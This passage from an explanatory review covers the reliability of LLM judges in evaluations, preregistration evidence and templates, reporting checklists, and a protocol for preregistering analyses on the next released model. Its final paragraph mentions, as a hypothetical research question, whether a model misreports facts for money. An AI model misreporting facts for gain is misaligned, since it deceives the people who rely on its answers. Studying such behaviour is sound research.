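
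### Comparing two systems

Many evaluations compare two systems to see which is better, and some errors then cancel. If a judge scores both systems 3 points too high, the difference between them is unaffected. Hard questions also lower both scores, so subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question (a paired comparison) removes much of the variation between questions.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models' averages are compared as though they had answered different problems, a gap of about 11 points is needed for significance. Pairing the results lowers this to about 8, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because the models write new answers each time, and once pairing cancels the difficulty of the problems, random variation between answers is often the larger part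 of the remaining error. Repeats hardly helped in the chatbot example because only one system was being scored and the judge was marking the same answers again.

A judge that favours one system over another is a harder problem. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, argues that Messing's approach assesses the quality of the scoring and not a benchmark's ability to tell systems apart, because it treats items as the thing being measured. Anand treats the systems as the thing being measured and defines reliability as the share of variance in their average scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, reliability cannot exceed

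σ²_system/(σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

Only more judges or a better scoring method can raise this ceiling. The criticism is fair for rankings, and Messing acknowledges that Total Evaluation Error does not yet capture the system-by-judge interaction. Messing's version is still right for questions such as whether a model passes a safety threshold.

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of up to 59 systems, including repeated samples from some of them, using questions from several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the reliability ceiling was 0.798 with six current judges, just under the conventional standard of 0.8. Adding three judges, one deliberately weak and one outdated, lowered it to 0.600 and raised the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items from 5 to 25. An evaluator can therefore make a benchmark look more or less reliable by choosing which judges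 to include.

The scoring method also matters. Replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. Asking judges to choose between two answers raised it to 0.986 in a smaller test, but introduced position bias.

Anand also found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a five-point range. All were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference that Anand could reliably detect with one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions. The threshold is based on the general rubric and all nine judges, so it is probably too high for a well-run current evaluation. But with MT-Bench's own method and 30 questions, the threshold was still 0.56, more than three times the median improvement.

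### Errors that a larger panel cannot remove

A pilot measures only how judges differ from one another. A bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers, does not increase the estimated judge variance, so a larger panel narrows the interval around the estimate without correcting the bias.

Judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula given earlier for repeated runs of an agent, the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas the expected number of such items would have been less than one if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate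 the shared errors.

A more reliable panel can therefore be only slightly more accurate. On a set of news summaries that experts had rated, Anand expanded the design from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' ratings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Sometimes the average across a panel of judges has no useful meaning. In Messing's ideology test, three judges compared pairs of texts. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first text 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. Messing left this test out of the coverage comparison because the overall average of 34% combined three incompatible answers. A researcher should find out why the judges disagree before calculating an interval.

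### What a small pilot can estimate

The estimated components depend on the judges and prompts in the pilot. With only three judges, the estimate of how much judges differ is very imprecise. If the three judges' average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.6 to 19 points, assuming a normal distribution. The estimate for prompts has the same problem, which may be worse if one language model wrote them all.

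Messing tested a $16 pilot with 30 items, three prompts and three judges against the full ideology data, which cost $75 for each scoring method. The pilot ranked the main sources of error correctly. Its projection of the total variance was within 6% for paired comparisons but about 26% too low for ratings. The pilot was a subset of the full data and used the same three judges, so the test cannot show how well a pilot predicts the results of other judges.

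A pilot on one model is also a poor predictor of another model's total error. In simulations, projections based on another model's error components were off by 55% to 154%, although they led to the wrong choice of improvement in only 9% to 13% of cases. A small pilot is therefore more useful for deciding where to spend money than for estimating the exact width of an interval.

### Why a small variance share can hide a large effect

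As with prompt sensitivity, a choice can account for little of the variance and still let a researcher raise the score by searching over its options. In the chatbot example, prompts account for only 7% of the variance of the average in the original design, and their standard deviation is 1 point. If she tries 20 prompts and reports the highest score, she gains about 1.9 points on average. If she also tries five judges, she gains another 3.5 points. The total gain of 5.4 points is larger than the ordinary margin of 3.9 points.

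The corrected margin of 7.3 points covers a gain of that size, but its 95% guarantee holds only if she chose the prompt and judge without looking at the resulting scores.

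## Preregistration, including for models not yet released

Readers normally have to trust that a researcher did not choose her configuration for its result. Preregistration gives them a dated public record of what she planned before she collected any data. For a registered report, a journal also has reviewers judge the plan and decides on publication before anyone knows the result. Preregistration restricts p-hacking and HARKing, and a registered report also stops the journal from favouring positive results.

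Medical researchers have registered trials for decades. Vaccaro notes that ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries. Psychologists and economists took up the practice later, through general sites such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted, which uses a short questionnaire.

### Evidence from psychology and economics

If preregistration reduces p-hacking, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects than other studies. Early comparisons in psychology found both. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies, compared with 0.36 in the rest. Registered reports differ even more from ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of them supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 96% of ordinary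 papers.

Those two comparisons did not match the studies by topic. A later one, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), paired each of 193 preregistered studies with a study from the same year that was not preregistered and cited much of the same literature. It excluded registered reports.

| Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
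| Average effect (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies that calculated the sample size they needed | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Preregistration was associated with better planning, but the study found no clear sign of less p-hacking. Vaccaro cites this study and two others as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, although this study found no significant difference in either.

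The null result is evidence against a large benefit from ordinary preregistration, but it can't rule out a modest one. In the preregistered papers, van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. In the others, they had to count nearly every reported test because authors rarely said which ones mattered most. Including minor tests probably lowered the share of positive results in the unregistered papers, hiding part of any difference. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways, which would make preregistration look more effective than it is.

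Evidence from economics suggests that the benefit of preregistration depends on how detailed the plan is. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers on randomised trials. They looked for more results that just reach significance than results that just miss it, which is a sign of p-hacking or of journals rejecting null results. Preregistration alone did not reduce the signs of either. Papers that also had a pre-analysis plan, which states the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them, showed fewer signs of both around the 5% threshold.

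Registration alone achieves so little because the main economics registry requires only a few basic facts about a trial and makes the analysis plan optional. Of the 83 papers that Brodeur and colleagues counted as preregistered, 44 had a plan. That is a small group, and these researchers chose to write one, so the benefit might not be the same if journals made plans compulsory.

A plan also does little if researchers depart from it without saying so. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study by Franco and colleagues, who compared published papers with the original designs of preregistered survey experiments. About 40% of the papers left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome. Readers could have discovered these omissions only by finding the original questionnaires.

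Deviations from a preregistration do little harm when researchers disclose them. While analysing their data, van den Akker and colleagues decided to exclude hypotheses that predicted no effect, because including them would have made their comparison unfair. They reported the result both ways, with p-values of 0.96 and 0.98, so readers can see that the change made no difference.

### Vaccaro's template

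A researcher who registers only that "an LLM judge will compare systems A and B" could still choose any of the 384 versions of the chatbot study. Vaccaro therefore proposes a template with separate fields for the choices that LLM experiments add. The table shows how the researcher in the chatbot study might fill it in.

| Field | Invented entry for the chatbot study |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Dated version of the judge, date of access, temperature 0, limit of 2,000 tokens |
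| Prompts | Full text of the system message, instructions and sample answers |
| Retrieval rules | Named search tool, retailer's website only, first five results in the tool's order |
| Outcome and test | Average score difference over 200 questions, paired test, significant if p < 0.05 |
| Exclusions | Ask again once if a reply has no score, then drop the question for both systems |
| Pilot history | 14 prompts and three judges tried on 30 other questions, where B usually won |
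| Robustness checks | Two other named judges, with both results reported |
| Sharing | All prompts, replies and code |

Vaccaro wants researchers to preregister the exact wording of their prompts. For an open-weight model, they also record the exact model file and numerical precision. If the study uses a model as a judge, they register its version and prompt, and how they will handle refusals by the judge or disagreement among several judges.

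Most registrations have no real equivalent of the pilot history. Trying 14 prompts is a normal part of designing a study, but readers should know if the researcher picked the last one because B won with it. They can then be more suspicious of a p-value of 0.04 than if she had written only one prompt.

Researchers can make some decisions only after seeing early results. The template allows this if they write down the decision rule beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, if the model answers fewer than 20% of the pilot questions correctly, the researcher gives it 500 more tokens of context, and if it answers more than 90% correctly, she switches to harder questions from a reserve set. This lets her adapt the difficulty without choosing whichever version supports her hypothesis.

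A researcher can still explore if she labels the results as exploratory. She can also preregister several models or a multiverse grid, provided she lists every option and reports every result.

### Why register an experiment that costs a dollar?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that preregistration suits experiments with high fixed costs. When a run costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" (quoted in Vaccaro).

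The argument has some force. If anyone can repeat a study with different prompts for a few dollars, someone should soon discover when a result depends on one lucky prompt. Economists also do not preregister their theoretical models, and Horton and colleagues regard simulations as closer to economic theory than to data, since researchers still have to confirm the results with people.

Horton and colleagues' own work shows what they would do instead. In one simulation, a shop raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, and agents with left-wing views judged this less fair than right-wing agents did. They repeated the simulation in ten other languages, with ten different scenarios, and with ten more that GPT-4 had written to break the pattern. The broad pattern held in all three tests, although in translation, agents described as liberal found the price rises slightly fairer than moderates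 did.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it lets researchers search through configurations without leaving a record. Reviews of published studies are also easy to redo with different inclusion rules, yet many researchers support registering them on sites such as PROSPERO. Sharing the code doesn't solve the problem, since others can repeat the published run but not the abandoned ones. They would have to pay for new runs and think of the right alternatives, whereas the original researcher already knows what she tried.

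Vaccaro's reply is convincing for studies whose main finding comes from an LLM, because reviewers seldom rerun experiments, even cheap ones, and the model may no longer be available when they try. The reply is less convincing for simulations that only help a researcher choose which experiment to run with people. If a simulation's result is wrong, she will run one failed experiment and see the mistake in the human data.

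A harder objection is that a researcher can try out prompts first and preregister afterwards. Vaccaro accepts that nothing prevents this. In the template, the researcher discloses her pilot runs and confirms that she hasn't started collecting data. Lying in a dated public record is riskier than omitting something from a paper, which may deter some people. But nobody outside her team can check how many prompts she tried.

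### What a reporting checklist leaves out

Researchers fill in a reporting checklist after a study to describe what they did. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) developed one called GUIDE-LLM in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They started with 29 candidate items, revised them after 68 experts had rated them, and then asked 80 experts to vote on the remaining 22. The checklist includes the 14 items that won more than two thirds of the votes.

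| Item | Votes to include |
|---|---|
| Model name and exact version | 100% |
| Exact prompts | 99% |
| Human validation of outputs | 85% |
| Filtering and other processing of replies | 78% |
| Conversation transcripts | 66% |
| Reasons for choosing the model | 54% |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 49% |
| Reasons for the prompt design | 36% |

The top four items in the table entered the checklist, and the bottom four became optional. Transcripts missed the checklist by one vote. Several experts said they had voted against useful items because the items did not apply to every study.

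A completed checklist describes the published configuration well but includes little about how the researcher chose it. None of the 14 items covers preregistration or the number of configurations she tried. She could run all 384 versions of the chatbot study, publish the best one and still fill in every item truthfully. In their supplement, Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could game results through prompts and settings, and suggest that preregistration may also be needed.

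Even basic reporting would be an improvement in some fields. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 papers from two leading conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 shared enough to run the study, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results. The guidelines go further than GUIDE-LLM in recommending that researchers share logs of the model's sessions and include an open-weight model for comparison.

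A study can use both a checklist and a preregistration. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 128 people read explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its GUIDE-LLM checklist reports that LLM judges had graded candidate explanations against experts' answers to help choose the model. The model was selected for accuracy rather than for participants' reactions, so the selection should not have biased the experiment. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which studies how models themselves behave, also includes a GUIDE-LLM checklist.

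### The problem with registering a model that already exists

When an LLM supplies the data, a researcher can see the results before she registers, which was not possible with the 128 people in that experiment. Some LLM studies have taken care to commit in advance. Linde and colleagues preregistered the decisions for their multiverse analyses, and *Read, Then Shade?* fixed its standard for robustness before running 2,400 further trials. But both studies used models that already existed, so readers must trust that nobody had tried the registered analysis first.

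In the chatbot study, the researcher could run every configuration, find one in which B wins, and only then register it. She could then run the official study with the same judge, the same questions and a temperature of zero. She would get almost the same scores as before, and the paper would look like a successful confirmation.

An honest researcher has a milder version of the problem. If she develops her prompt on the 200 questions she plans to analyse, she already knows roughly what the final run will show. She could instead develop it on 50 questions and collect 200 new ones after registering. This removes any advantage that came from luck with the first questions. It doesn't help if the prompt favours B's writing style, because the prompt will favour that style on new questions too. Many studies, such as one that analyses every speech in a parliament, also can't collect new material.

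*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams repeat a study's exact specification on later models. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) make this part of the original study in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
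2. Preregister all of them, with rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The researcher can try as many configurations as she likes in the first step, but she can't try any of them on the model that will decide the result. The eligibility rules must be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies. She might list certain model families, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and say what happens if a company launches a new family. She also needs to say how many unusable replies she will accept before moving on to the next model. Without such rules, she could run the new model, dislike the result and declare the model unsuitable.

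The wait for a new model is usually short. Thomas and colleagues calculated that someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, and who accepted models from any of the four companies studied, would have waited a median of 10.3 days and an average of 14.5. The longest gap between releases was 49 days, over the winter. For Google's models alone, the longest gap was 89 days.

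### The test with 20 models

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews as written by people or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero. The team counted a result as false if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI.

The other task used 100 pairs of food diaries, with each pair covering two consecutive days for one person. Models were asked to choose the day with fewer calories. An unscrupulous researcher might claim that a diet programme had started between the two days. There was no programme, and the second day was lower in calories in about half of the pairs. For this task, a result counted as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

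The team ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations changed only the sampling settings or the number of items in each request. Others hinted at the desired answer, for example by calling the second day a follow-up in which healthier substitutions might appear. Whenever a configuration gave a false result, the team checked whether it also gave one on the next model released that gave usable replies.

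Fourteen of the models were already available when Thomas and colleagues preregistered their own study on March 25, 2026. xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. The last row of the table shows what happened to the false results from the model just before Grok 4.20. The first two rows also include that model.

| Test | False results | Did not recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|
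| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The percentages are imprecise because there are so few cases. The 95% intervals are 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries. A more cunning researcher could register the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of false results still failed to recur with either strategy, or at least 50% when the team analyzed each company's models separately.

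The team disclosed a small deviation in the preregistered run, which used GPT-5.4, a recent release that the registration had not listed among the existing models. All seven of the run's false results came from this model. Using its predecessor, GPT-5.3, would have made the protocol look slightly better, because GPT-5.3 had five false results and none of them recurred on Grok 4.20.

### Does the protocol miss real effects?

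Thomas and colleagues also tested whether real effects survive the protocol, since one that always reported "no effect" would block every false result. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model detected an effect, they checked how often the next model detected it too, and compared that rate with how often the original model detected it again on resampled diaries. The two rates were similar, and their confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size.

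This is reassuring, but overlapping intervals can't exclude a small loss, and the lenient 53% threshold makes effects easy to detect. A model that chooses the second day 60% of the time on average will reach 53% in about 94% of runs with 100 pairs. It will reach 59%, which a one-sided test at the 5% level requires, in only about 62% of runs.

### How much of the result could be luck

The 53% threshold also affects the main result for the diaries, though Thomas and colleagues do not report the calculation that shows this. A model that tossed a fair coin for each of the 100 pairs would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs. If it tossed the coins again, about 69% of those false results would fail to recur, which is close to the observed 72.7%.

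A coin is only a rough comparison, because models read the diaries and all read the same ones. The published results allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the coin. Of the 184 usable runs on the diaries, 44 (24%) gave a false result. When a configuration gave a false result on one model, it gave another on the next model 27% of the time. A false result on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the same configuration would give one on the next.

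These figures are noisy. Two of the configurations used the same prompt at a temperature of zero and differed only in top-p, which should have no effect at that temperature. Yet none of the five false results from one configuration recurred on the next model, while five of the seven from the other did.

The calculation undermines the idea that the 72.7% arose because the configurations exploited weaknesses peculiar to one model, which the protocol then exposed. Most of the false results were also too small to matter in an ordinary significance test, and only 2 of the 184 runs reached 59%. The diary task therefore shows little about how the protocol would handle a prompt that strongly and reliably pushes models towards the desired answer.

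Committing in advance still makes sense because a researcher who gets a lucky result needs a fresh test that she can't repeat until she gets the result she wants. The next model seems to provide one, but the old model would not. In the two nearly identical configurations, 8 of the 12 false results also appeared in the other run on the same model, so a researcher who registered her lucky configuration and reran it on that model would usually have "confirmed" a false result. New diaries might have worked as well as a new model, but the study did not compare them.

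The peer reviews give better evidence about real bias. Only 23 of the 197 usable runs (12%) gave a false result, but 6 of those 23 (26%) recurred on the next model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of the reviews to AI when it read them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it read ten at once. The model released before it also gave false results in two of the three configurations with ten at once. Some biases pass from one model to the next, and the protocol can't prevent those.

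### When to register for the next model

A researcher could still register several configurations privately and publish only the one that gives the desired result. Four of the six models released after the team's registration gave a false result with at least one of the 11 configurations. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations and that OSF makes registrations public after a set period. If the researcher registers all 11 configurations openly, readers can at least correct for 11 tests.

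The protocol also assumes that the researcher can't use the model before its release. Employees of the company that makes it and outside testers with early access can, so they would have to exclude that company's models or wait for one they haven't been able to try.

The chatbot study suits the protocol well because its claim is about systems A and B, and the judge is only a measuring tool. The researcher can store the answers now and have the next eligible model score them. The new model may share the older judges' biases, so she still needs human ratings.

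The protocol doesn't suit a study of how one particular model behaves. If the question is whether GPT-6.2 Astra misreports facts for money, testing its successor won't answer it. In such a study, the researcher can instead preregister the analysis and then have someone else write new scenarios. That protects her result from luck in the original scenarios, although readers still have to trust her account of how many prompts she tried.
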